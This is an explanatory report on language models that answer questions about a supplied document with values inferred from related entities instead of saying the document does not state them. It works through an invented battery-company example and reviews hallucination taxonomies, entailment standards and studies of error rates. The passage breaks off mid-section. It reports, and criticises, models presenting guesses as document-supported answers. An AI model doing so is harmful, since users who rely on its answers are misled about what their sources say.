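# When a language model infers a fact that its source document does not state

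## What is the error, and how does it look in a simple document?

People often use a large language model, a program that generates text, to answer questions about a document. They paste in a contract, a report or a news story, tell the model to answer from it, and ask for a fact. If the document does not state that fact, the model should abstain, which means replying that the document does not give the answer. The error occurs when the model instead gives a definite value that it inferred from other things in the document. This error is easy to miss because the answer fits the document so well.

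Here is an invented document about two invented companies:

> Norvale Cells makes battery packs in Leeds and Bradford. In March it approved a third plant, to open in 2028. Harrow Civil, a contractor based in Hull, will build it.

A model asked where the third plant will be should abstain, because the document gives the plant's opening year and builder but not its location.

The source document is the text that the user supplies with the instruction to answer from it. The target entity is what the question is about, here the third plant. Related entities are others in the same document that have some link to the target entity, here the plants in Leeds and Bradford and the contractor Harrow Civil. The text gives a location for each of these related entities, which makes the wrong answers below easy to produce.

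### Three wrong answers

Suppose the model answers "Leeds". As an argument, that would run:

1. Norvale makes battery packs in Leeds and Bradford.
2. Norvale has approved a third plant.
3. Companies put new plants in cities where they already have one. *(Not in the document.)*
4. So the third plant will be in Leeds.

The claim about where companies put new plants is the missing premise, the unstated assumption that the inference needs. It is unreliable, since a company may expand to get away from its current location. It also fits Bradford as well as Leeds, so to choose one city the model would need another assumption, perhaps that the city named first is the main site.

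"Hull" has a different route:

1. Harrow Civil will build the third plant.
2. Harrow Civil has its base in Hull.
3. Contractors build near their own offices. *(Not in the document.)*
4. So the third plant will be in Hull.

Again, the assumption would not be enough even if it were true, because "near Hull" includes many places outside Hull.

"Leeds" and "Hull" are transferred values, which are wrong answers that appear in the document but belong to a related entity. A sister site is in Leeds, and the contractor is in Hull.

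"Yorkshire" is less obvious, because the word appears nowhere in the text:

1. Norvale's existing plants are in Leeds and Bradford, and its contractor is in Hull.
2. Leeds, Bradford and Hull are all in Yorkshire.
3. A company puts a new plant in the same region as its other plants and its contractor. *(Not in the document.)*
4. So the third plant will be in Yorkshire.

This is a derived value, a wrong answer that the document never mentions and that the model worked out from related entities. The model assumed two things that the document doesn't state: that the three cities are in Yorkshire, and that the plant will be there too. The second assumption is the one that fails, because the cities' location, which anyone can check on a map, gives no reason to think the plant will be in the same region.

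These chains are reconstructions of what would have to be true for each answer to follow. A model may produce "Hull" without following any similar steps.

### From prompt to answer

The model receives a prompt, here the instruction, the document and the question. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how most such models predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model computes a probability for every token it knows, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Once the text reads "The third plant will be in", nearly all the likely continuations are names of places, and the prompt contains three of them. Nothing in this basic procedure checks whether the document contains the answer. An abstention is also a string of tokens, so the model abstains only if it picks those tokens over ones such as "Leeds". *Why Language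 Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the outcome to a student's guess at a hard exam question.

To answer questions about a text, a model has to keep track of which value goes with which entity, such as Hull with Harrow Civil. Researchers call this internal link "binding". Later sections explain how binding produces transferred values and how a model reaches a value like "Yorkshire".

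Many models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work out the answer before giving it. A user can also ask afterwards why the model answered as it did, and the reply is a justification. If the model answered "Hull", the justification might be "Harrow Civil, which is based in Hull, is building the plant." That sentence agrees with the document, but it doesn't show that the plant is in Hull.

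### Supported and true

An answer is supported if the source document states it or if it follows from what the document states. (The next section discusses what "follows" should mean.) An answer is true if it matches the world. An answer can have either property without the other.

If Norvale announces next year that the third plant will be in Sheffield, "Leeds" and "Hull" will turn out to be false and "Yorkshire" true, since Sheffield is in Yorkshire. If it announces Sunderland instead, all three will be false. Neither announcement would change the source document, so "Yorkshire" would remain unsupported in both cases.

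"Yorkshire" is admittedly the best guess of the three. Leeds, Bradford and Hull are separate cities inside it, so

$$P(\text{Yorkshire}) \ge P(\text{Leeds}) + P(\text{Bradford}) + P(\text{Hull}).$$

A vaguer answer is more likely to be right, but even if it is right, it is still a guess, and the user asked what the document gives. Someone who reads "Yorkshire" as a fact from the document may start looking for suppliers there.

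Conversely, a document can support a false answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to that document. The document supports the false answer "Mars", but the model answers "Paris", which is true and contradicts the document.

Researchers disagree about whether true but unsupported additions do any harm. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that summarize a news article in one sentence. One system correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. They accept such additions if they improve the summary and agree with background knowledge. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model answers in which human annotators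 marked the unsupported words, is stricter. It counts a police officer's name as an error if the supplied text does not contain it, even if the name might be correct, because models often get such details wrong and their knowledge goes out of date.

For questions like the one about Norvale, the stricter rule is better. The user has told the model to answer from the document, and general knowledge cannot settle where a company will build its next plant. The results from Maynez and colleagues also support this rule, since over 90% of the details in their summaries that did not come from the article were wrong. Their 2020 systems were far weaker than today's, so we can infer little about current models from the figure, but it does show that plausibility was a poor guide to truth in those systems' summaries.

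### What researchers call it

Output of this kind is usually called hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. These are two different faults, and *FaithBench* (2024), a test of machine-written summaries, counts only the second. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that says "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination, even though it is true. This second sense is the one that matters for the Norvale question.

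Researchers have long divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions: an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one of the survey's extrinsic examples, which is close to the error discussed here, a system received a hotel's name and price range and wrote that the hotel was "in san diego", a location that its input did not contain. By this definition "Leeds", "Hull" and "Yorkshire" are all extrinsic, because the document rules none of them out.

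The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed meaning. When Maynez and colleagues introduced them to summarization, they classified hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations misused terms from the document, and extrinsic ones brought in terms that it never introduced. One summary in their study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although in the article Khan was a likely candidate and the mayor was Boris Johnson. The summary moved the office from one politician to another, much as Hull moves from the contractor to the plant. On this older definition, "Leeds" and "Hull" are intrinsic and "Yorkshire" is extrinsic, which matches the distinction between transferred and derived values. The match is imperfect because Maynez and colleagues also describe extrinsic hallucinations as ignoring the source altogether, and "Yorkshire" depends heavily on the source.

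More recent papers have changed the definitions again. Bang and colleagues measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data, and widen intrinsic hallucination to include content that the input does not support. The wider definition would make all three Norvale answers intrinsic, but the paper's definition of extrinsic hallucination also mentions content that the input can neither support nor refute, so the two categories overlap for such content. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict or "overstep" the input, which also covers all three answers. A reported rate of "intrinsic hallucination" may therefore include or exclude this error, depending on the definition the researchers used.

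*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) would not count this error as a hallucination. It asks evaluators to specify a reference world, which may simply be a document, and to label each claim true, false or unknown. Only false claims count as hallucinations. With the Norvale text as the reference, "the plant will be in Hull" is unknown. The natural fix is to assess what the answer implies as well. When a model is told to answer from a document, its answer implies that the document gives that answer, which is false here.

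Two labels describe the error more directly. Niu and colleagues use "subtle introduction of baseless information" for inferred details, insights or sentiments that go beyond the supplied text. This category covers all three answers and much else. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses "circumstantial inference" for a similar fault in summaries of conversations.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest test. It describes a detector, a program or model that judges whether the source document supports an answer. The detector sorts each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. For every entailed or contradicted claim, it must produce an evidence span, the exact words in the document that support or refute the claim. (Elsewhere "evidence span" means words offered as support.) A baseless claim has no evidence span. The claim that the Norvale plant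 is in Hull is baseless because no words in the document place the plant in Hull or anywhere else.

The word "faithful" has two meanings in this research. Ji and colleagues call an output faithful when it stays consistent with its source. Researchers who study explanations call a reasoning trace or justification faithful when it describes what actually produced the answer. The two properties are independent. If a model answers "Hull" and accurately explains that it assumed contractors build near home, its explanation is faithful but its answer is unsupported. In the rest of this report, "faithful" describes only explanations, and "supported" describes answers.

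### Neighbouring errors

In pure invention, the model makes up a fact without relying on the document. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model praises its unique collections. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which classifies hallucinations into eleven kinds, lists fabricated entities separately from baseless information for a similar reason. If we changed the document so that Norvale's plants were in Lyon and Grenoble and its contractor was in Marseille, a location that the model had transferred or derived from the text should also be in France, but an invented industrial estate need not be.

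Misreading happens when the document contains the answer but the model gets it wrong. If the model says that the third plant will open in 2027, a reader can point to "2028" in the document. Misreading is harder to recognize when the wrong value also comes from the text. In a case from Niu and colleagues, a passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and added that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The model gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. This is still a misreading, although it looks like a transferred value, because the right range was in the same sentence. A detector that searches for contradictions could find that conflict, but it would find none for "Hull".

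A model may also treat missing information as a "no". Niu and colleagues gave models business records in which some fields, such as Wi-Fi, could be empty, and some models treated an empty field as "false". As in the Norvale question, a missing fact can lead to an error, but here the value does not come from a related entity.

Recall is the hardest to separate from inference. A model trained on text about a real company may answer from memory and ignore the document. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) warns that a model answering questions about a legal document or a staff rulebook may substitute rules from elsewhere. Yu and colleagues found a small, clear example in which the text named a plaintiff "Joe Doe" but the model wrote "John Doe", presumably because that is the usual placeholder name. Norvale does not exist, so no model can remember where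 its third plant will be. "Yorkshire" does draw on memory, but only for general geography, which the model combines with the document.

When a document is about a real subject, the model's answer alone may not show which error occurred. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The paragraphs did not name the temple, but the model answered "Eihei-ji", which is a real temple. It may have remembered a fact about the mentor, or it may have inferred a likely temple from the information in the paragraphs.

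## When does a document support an inference?

The Norvale document supports some sentences that it does not contain. "A company from Hull will build Norvale's third plant" does not appear in the text, but it must be true if the text is true. A model that never drew such conclusions would be of little use for answering questions. The error comes from treating "the third plant will be in Hull" as if it also followed from the text.

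### Four kinds of inference

In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) follows the usual practice of dividing all other inferences into induction, which relies purely on statistics such as observed frequencies, and abduction, which picks the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* covers inferences from what normally happens to what has happened or will happen. Here is a Norvale example of each:

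- Deduction: Harrow Civil has its base in Hull and will build the third plant, so a company from Hull will build the third plant.
- Induction: Both of Norvale's existing plants are in Yorkshire, so the third will be too.
- Abduction: A site near Hull would best explain why Norvale hired a contractor from Hull, so the site is near Hull.
- Defeasible reasoning: Companies normally expand close to their existing plants, so the third plant will be close to Leeds or Bradford.

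Some researchers use "defeasible" more widely. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, count induction and abduction as types of defeasible inference. The wider usage suits the Norvale question because, for every inference in the list except the deduction, a new fact can overturn the conclusion without contradicting any premise.

The philosopher John Pollock described two ways that new information can defeat an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a planning application for a battery plant in Sunderland. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. Learning that Harrow Civil works all over Britain would remove the reason for expecting the plant near Hull, without suggesting that it is somewhere else.

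This weakness suggests a test, which is to add a sentence consistent with the document and check whether the answer can still be true. "The third plant will be in Sunderland" is consistent with the Norvale text but rules out the answer "Yorkshire", so that answer is not a deduction. The answer "a company from Hull will build it" is a deduction, because no consistent addition can rule it out.

### The missing premise as a warrant

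The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the data behind it, and a warrant, which is the principle that leads from the data to the claim. Four claims about Norvale look like this:

| Claim | Data in the document | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| A company from Hull will build the third plant | Harrow Civil has its base in Hull and will build the plant | Only the meaning of the words |
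| Norvale's existing plants are in Yorkshire | The plants are in Leeds and Bradford | Leeds and Bradford are in Yorkshire |
| The third plant will be in Hull | Harrow Civil has its base in Hull and will build the plant | Contractors build near their own offices |
| The third plant will be in Yorkshire | The plants are in Leeds and Bradford, and the contractor is in Hull | A company puts a new plant in the same region as its other plants and its contractor |

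The data are accurate in every row, and the first and third claims have the same data, but the warrants differ. Those in the last two rows are generalizations with many exceptions, and nothing in the document suggests that they hold for Norvale. The error is therefore making a claim whose warrant is a missing premise that the reader has no good reason to grant.

*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) also lists three optional parts of Toulmin's scheme: backing, qualifier and rebuttal. For "Hull", the backing might be a survey of where contractors work, the qualifier "probably", and the rebuttal "unless the contractor works nationwide". A model that answers "Hull" gives only the claim. If it justifies the answer by mentioning where the contractor is based, it adds the data but not the warrant.

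But the claim about the existing plants also depends on a fact the document leaves out, and few people would call that claim an error. The disagreement is over which missing premises a reader may supply.

### What would a reader conclude?

The most permissive of the well-known standards comes from research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini introduced a shared test of this task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They based their standard on what people would typically infer, given common background knowledge. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* credits Dagan and colleagues with a later wording, in which a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

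One of the 2005 examples describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organizers counted this as entailed because it is very probable, although it is not a deduction, since the cardinal could have been badly wounded and died in 1994.

"Yorkshire" is harder to classify. A reader who believes that companies usually expand near home might well call it "most likely true". The 2005 guidelines set a higher bar. An inference had to be "very probable", and annotators were to avoid examples whose probability was positive but not clearly very high. They would probably have left out a question like the Norvale one, so the standard doesn't clearly settle whether the document supports "Yorkshire".

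In *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) examined how lenient this standard is. They gave three experts in logic or linguistics 150 pairs from the third edition of the challenge, all labelled as entailed. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis then reviewed the experts' answers and judged that 44 pairs held as they stood, 64 held only if a reasonable missing premise was added, and 42 did not hold. The experts had instructions to be especially wary of missing premises, which probably made them stricter than ordinary readers.

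One of the 64 closely resembles a transferred value. Carl Smith was in a coma after a skating accident, and on August 8 his parents consented to doctors turning off his life support. The hypothesis, accepted in the original dataset, is that Smith died on August 8. To infer the date of death from the date of consent, a reader must assume that doctors turned off the life support the same day and that doing so always results in death.

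Experts can also agree on which premise is missing and still disagree on the label. One text described Philip Morris as the company that makes Marlboro cigarettes, and the hypothesis was that Philip Morris owns the Marlboro brand. Two experts answered yes, provided that making a product implies owning its brand, and the third answered no because it doesn't.

### What does the document say?

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. An answer passes if a generic hearer would agree to the sentence "According to the document, X", where X is the answer. Annotators apply this test without assuming anything beyond what the text conveys. They also imagine that they wrote the document and ask whether they would consider the answer an accurate account of it.

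A short answer must be expanded into a full sentence before it is checked against the document. For example, "Hull" becomes "Norvale's third plant will be in Hull". This step is important for transferred values because the document contains the word "Hull" but nothing that supports the full sentence.

The guidelines are sometimes strict. If a document gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, the answer "late 1904" fails. A summary of a rugby match fails partly because it names the stadium, which is not in the article. But the test allows arithmetic, so a document that gives George Harrison's date of birth and an album's release date supports a statement of his age at the release.

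"Yorkshire" clearly fails. "According to the document, Norvale's third plant will be in Yorkshire" is false, and whoever wrote the document would say so.

The "generic hearer" is the weak point because annotators know different things. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans see this as a paraphrase because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers cannot confirm it from the article.

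Ding and colleagues therefore add a separate label, "Out-Dependent". If $D$ is the document, $E$ is knowledge about the world and $s$ is the sentence under test, then $s$ is Out-Dependent when

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad D \cup E \vDash s,$$

where $\vDash$ means "logically implies". In other words, the sentence does not follow from the document alone, but it does follow from the document and outside knowledge together. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences in their dataset received this label, so the gray area is not small.

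"Norvale's existing plants are in Yorkshire" is "Out-Dependent". "The third plant will be in Yorkshire" is "Fabricated", the label for a sentence that does not contradict the document but that neither the document nor outside knowledge supports. But if Norvale had already announced a site in Sheffield, the announcement would be part of $E$, and the same answer would be "Out-Dependent" even if the model had only guessed. The label depends on whether outside knowledge could confirm the sentence, not on how the model reached it.

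For questions like the Norvale one, the best test is the "according to" test with a limited allowance for common knowledge. An answer is supported if it follows from the document together with the meanings of words, arithmetic, and facts that none of the document's likely readers would dispute. This permits "the existing plants are in Yorkshire" but excludes any premise about where companies usually build. Some cases, such as the green jackets, remain unclear because they depend on who the readers are.

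### What does silence mean?

What a document leaves out can also support an inference. In a closed-world reading, anything the document omits is false, while in an open-world reading it is unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defeasible reasoning gives the example of a flight database, which shows that no flight leaves at a certain time by not listing one. A passenger who treated the existence of an unlisted flight as unknown would be misusing the database.

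A closed-world reading does not work for the Norvale text. It makes "the third plant will be in Yorkshire" false because the text does not say so, but it rules out every other location for the same reason, and the plant has to be somewhere. The weaker conclusion that Norvale has not yet chosen a site is also unsafe, because the company may have chosen one and kept it private.

The location is unknown under the open-world reading, which is the right result. Logic tests have long labeled such cases "unknown". In an example that Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis reproduce, a Scandinavian won the Nobel Prize and every Swede is Scandinavian, so the correct answer to whether a Swede won is "unknown". Neither reading yields "Yorkshire", so a model that gives this answer has added information that cannot be inferred from the document's silence.

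### Do annotators agree?

*FaithBench* has two labels for borderline cases. An addition is "questionable" if it is not clearly a hallucination and people may classify it differently. An addition is "benign" if it is clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. Other clear hallucinations are "unwanted". The "benign" label overlaps with "circumstantial inference" in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*.

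The annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, often disagreed about the middle labels, "benign" and "questionable". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.748 for the two clear classes, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was treated as a separate class and "benign" was grouped with "consistent". The summaries in the benchmark were chosen because automatic detectors had disagreed about them, so annotators would probably agree more often about ordinary summaries.

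The labels are unstable because they depend on how much a mistake would harm the reader. Someone who is merely curious about Norvale might find "Yorkshire" a sensible addition and call it benign. A supplier about to rent a warehouse would call it unwanted, even if both readers agreed on what the document says and how likely "Yorkshire" is to be correct.

The problem extends beyond one benchmark. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous and another 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label. The most common source of ambiguity was context, a category that includes documents with incomplete information. These figures are minimums because the researchers hand-checked only 344 examples, which an automatic filter had picked out.

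Developers of detectors also have to decide when a document supports an inference. Their instructions range from "directly verifiable" in *HalluGuard* (2025), through "strongly implied" in *FaithLens* (2025), to "reasonable inference" in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026).

### Several kinds of support

If people cannot agree on where "supported" ends and "unsupported" begins, one response is to replace the two labels with more specific ones. Sarkar and colleagues propose a set of support relations, such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deductive support, inductive support, and support that depends on added assumptions. A reader would then see how an answer relates to its source as well as whether it has one.

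They illustrate the need with a report about a fictional company, Acme. When they asked four commercial systems for Acme's revenue, one repeated the exact figure, \$847.2 million, and another rounded it to "over \$847 million". A third wrote "revenue" where the report had "total revenue", on the unstated assumption that the user meant total revenue. A conventional check would call all of these answers supported, although some need more scrutiny than others.

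Sarkar and colleagues describe how to build and test a set of relations, but they have not yet done so. They also raise the serious difficulty that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise. Even the step from "the cat sat on the mat" to "an animal sat on the mat" assumes that a cat is an animal.

The difficulty is worse than that example suggests, because a suitable premise exists for every possible answer. For any document $D$ and any answer $s$,

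$$D,\; (D \rightarrow s) \vDash s.$$

The added premise, $D \rightarrow s$, is that if the document is true, so is the answer. With this premise, the Norvale text would count as supporting the claim about a plant in Lisbon. "Support that depends on added assumptions" would therefore cover all three wrong Norvale answers unless the assumptions were limited in some way.

The label could still help if the reader sees the assumption. For example, a reader can easily reject "Hull, assuming that contractors build near their own offices". "Hull (supported with assumptions)" would be worse than no label, because it makes a guess look like it passed a check.

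### The case for allowing such inferences

The best argument for a looser standard is that writers leave out knowledge they share with their readers and expect them to fill it in. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. A report for British readers, for example, need not explain that Leeds is in Yorkshire. A model limited to the literal text would miss much of what the author meant to convey.

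This is a good reason to allow common knowledge, but it does not justify "Yorkshire". Readers of the Norvale text do not already know where the third plant will be, and many would want to know. Under the maxim, an author who knew the location and was free to publish it should have included it. Its absence suggests that the author did not know it or could not publish it.

A second argument is that a literal standard counts useful inferences as errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) makes this argument for medicine, using notes that language models wrote from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. A model judge instructed to flag everything the conversation did not explicitly state reported a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. A second judge, which could accept inferences that a trained clinician would draw and could consult medical reference data, reported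 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The second judge and the annotators may not have flagged the same claims despite their similar averages, but the gap between the two judges shows how much the standard can change a reported error rate.

The looser standard allows, for example, the inference that a patient who describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids likely has a peptic ulcer. The clinical note is supposed to include an assessment, so inferring a diagnosis is part of the task. Someone who asks what location the Norvale document gives for the plant has not asked for an assessment.

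Augnito Research's domain needs a great deal of inference, but even the looser standard requires the judge to reject any specific drug, dose, frequency or duration that has no equivalent in the conversation. The usual dose for a condition might be an excellent guess about what a patient takes, but an error could harm the patient. How much inference to allow depends on the domain and on how much harm a wrong value could do. The location of a plant is the same kind of detail as a dose.

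### A fair estimate at 0.7

Some guesses are nevertheless well founded. Suppose that a survey of 100 companies similar to Norvale found that 70 of them built their next plant in the same county as their existing ones. (The numbers are invented, and Yorkshire counts as one county.) Without other information,

$$P(\text{third plant in Yorkshire}) = \frac{70}{100} = 0.7.$$

This is a fair estimate, and it may be useful to someone who must plan now. It is an induction, like this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction: 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both. Philosophers debate whether such a conclusion should include its probability. In the Norvale case it should, because "the third plant will be in Yorkshire" leaves out the 30% chance of being wrong.

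The estimate still does not report what the document states, because it comes from a survey outside the document. A different survey, perhaps one of only battery makers, might give 0.5 or 0.9, and nothing in the document shows which survey to use. Even if the document included the survey, it would support only the statement that 70% of similar companies built in the same county, not a statement about where Norvale will build.

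A model can offer the estimate honestly by first saying that the document does not state the fact: "The document does not give the location. In a survey of similar companies, 70% built in the same county, which would be Yorkshire." This reply includes the warrant and the qualifier, so the reader can judge both.

The difference matters in practice when there are many answers. Suppose an analyst has a model extract plant locations from 200 documents. Half of the documents state the location, and the model copies it correctly. The other half do not, so the model guesses, and 70% of its guesses are right. The expected number of errors is $100 \times 0.3 = 30$, or 15% of the list. To find those errors, the analyst must check all 200 entries if the guesses look the same as the copied values, but only 100 if the model marks the guesses as estimates.

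## How often do models do this, and where has it been seen?

No widely used benchmark reports a rate for exactly this error. For a given set of questions, the rate would be a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{error}) = P(M) \times P(V \mid M) \times P(R \mid V, M).$$

$M$ means the document lacks the fact, $V$ means the model gives a definite value instead of abstaining, and $R$ means the value comes from related entities. $P(M)$ depends on the documents and the questions, not on the model. Abstention benchmarks, which a later section covers, estimate $P(V \mid M)$. The last probability is the hardest to measure because someone has to trace each wrong value to its origin.

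A rate also needs a clear denominator. Suppose a lawyer asks a model 1,000 questions about a set of contracts. The contracts answer 900 of the questions. For the other 100, the model abstains 50 times and gives a definite value 50 times, and it takes 30 of those values from related entities. This error occurs on 3% of all the questions but 30% of the questions the contracts cannot answer.

The best-known public tests of grounding, Vectara's hallucination leaderboard and Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, do not isolate the error either. They score whether a model's text is supported by a supplied document, so an invented industrial estate, a misread opening year and the inferred "Hull" would all count against a model in the same way.

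### Summaries of conversations

The closest early measurement comes from *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, which introduced the category "circumstantial inference". The researchers had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller open model, summarize short conversations from two public datasets. One contains chat messages that linguists made up, and the other spoken dialogues. Two linguists who work as fact-checkers marked every part of a summary that distorted the conversation or added something that was neither common knowledge nor a logical inference. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the marked parts by type.

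In one conversation, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" and says there is no time to bring home the video game Peyton wants. The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The missing premise is that someone who says "honey" to a person who wants a video game is talking to their child. The researchers consider this plausible, but "honey" suits a husband or wife as well, and many adults play video games. In another conversation, Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 called Johnny "their son". This inference falls in the same category but is much safer, although Johnny could be a grandson.

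About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors from GPT-4 and Alpaca combined, compared with 1% of the errors from BART, an older model trained specifically to summarize.

The newer models made more circumstantial inferences than BART did. These inferences rose from 1% of errors to 38%. A drop in other errors cannot account for this rise, although logical errors did fall from over half of BART's errors to 17% of the newer models'. If the number of circumstantial inferences had stayed the same, the total number of errors would have had to fall by a factor of 38, but Alpaca's summaries contained errors more often than BART's. The increase is less strange than it sounds, because a model needs some grasp of family life to infer "daughter" from "honey".

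Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough rate for GPT-4:

$$0.23 \times 0.38 \approx 0.09.$$

So perhaps one summary in eleven contained a circumstantial inference. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it assumes that GPT-4's errors had the same mix as the pooled errors and that each flawed summary contained only one error.

The rate seems to depend heavily on the type of document. The researchers contrast their 23% with an earlier rate of under 5% for GPT-3's summaries of news articles. A likely reason is that journalists explain who everyone is, while people texting each other leave out what they both know. If so, models should make more of these inferences from terse documents such as emails, meeting notes and database entries than from carefully written reports.

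The study also counted misattributions, in which a summary credits a statement or information to the wrong person. They made up 58% of the newer models' referential errors (errors about who or what a phrase refers to), compared with 5% of BART's. In the published example, one speaker said "Please call me or send e-mail", and the summary attributed the offer to the other speaker. The conversation shows who made the offer, so this error is a misreading rather than a transferred value.

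The researchers also tested whether detectors could find the errors. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of flawed summaries it caught and the percentage of sound summaries it passed. Random guessing scores 50% on average. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about both texts | 47.5% | 49.5% |
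| SummaC-Conv, which tests for entailment | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT with a yes-or-no question | 73.0% | 60.3% |
| ChatGPT with a separate prompt for each type of error, plus examples | 75.6% | 70.3% |

The first two detectors did no better than guessing on either set of summaries. ChatGPT did much better, but its score fell almost 13 points between the older models' summaries and the newer models'. The last method, which the researchers designed, included a prompt just for circumstantial inferences and then rechecked everything it had flagged. It held up best but was poor at locating the unsupported words. It found only 31% of what the annotators had marked, and only 36% of what it flagged was correct.

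### Newsroom questions in 2025

Those models and detectors are long out of date. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested more recent tools on work a reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to testimony in particular court cases. Each tool received 10, 100 or 300 of the documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

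Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, but the sample is too small to rank the tools with confidence. If all three had the same underlying rate, NotebookLM would still have two or fewer of the 12 flawed responses about 7% of the time by chance. One person checked all the responses, and all the documents were about a single topic.

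The types of error are more informative than the rate. The tools seldom got names or numbers wrong. They more often added confident descriptions of the documents themselves, such as that a legal filing was "intended for legal practitioners". This is close to a derived value. The document does not state its audience, so the tool apparently inferred one from the type of document, assuming that filings are for lawyers. Unlike the "Yorkshire" case, this one involved no related entity. In a more serious case, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

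Other errors, such as presenting a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact, removed the source of a claim without filling any gap. Several of the hallucinations also contained made-up quotations, so Hagar and colleagues are slightly too generous when they conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations".

The study also did not set out to ask for missing facts. Its most specific question named two documents, and the researchers made sure both were in every set. A test with many questions like the one about Norvale's third plant could produce a very different rate.

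### A test with another company's facts

Two Bloomberg researchers, Havaldar and Santus (2026), used questions much closer to the Norvale one. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, they asked six models about the headquarters, founding year, industry and key people of about 2,000 listed companies. In one condition, they gave the models the opening paragraph of a similar company's Wikipedia page, with that company's name replaced by the target's. Accuracy dropped substantially, and the models often copied the other company's facts. Larger models made this mistake less often.

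The wrong answers came from another company, but after the substitution the text states those facts as the target's. An answer that repeats them is therefore supported by the text but false, and is not a transferred value. The questions were also multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones, so the models could not abstain.

A small change to the design would measure the error directly. The researchers could leave the other company's name in place, delete the target's headquarters from the text, and add the option "not stated". The share of answers that named the other company's city would then be the rate at which models transfer a value from one company to another.

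### Profiles built from three facts

The largest recent count of unsupported inferences comes from *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), a study of over-inference, which is when a model makes claims about a user that go beyond the available evidence. The researchers gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, such as the user's job and a hobby. The models then did six tasks for each user, including writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's apartment.

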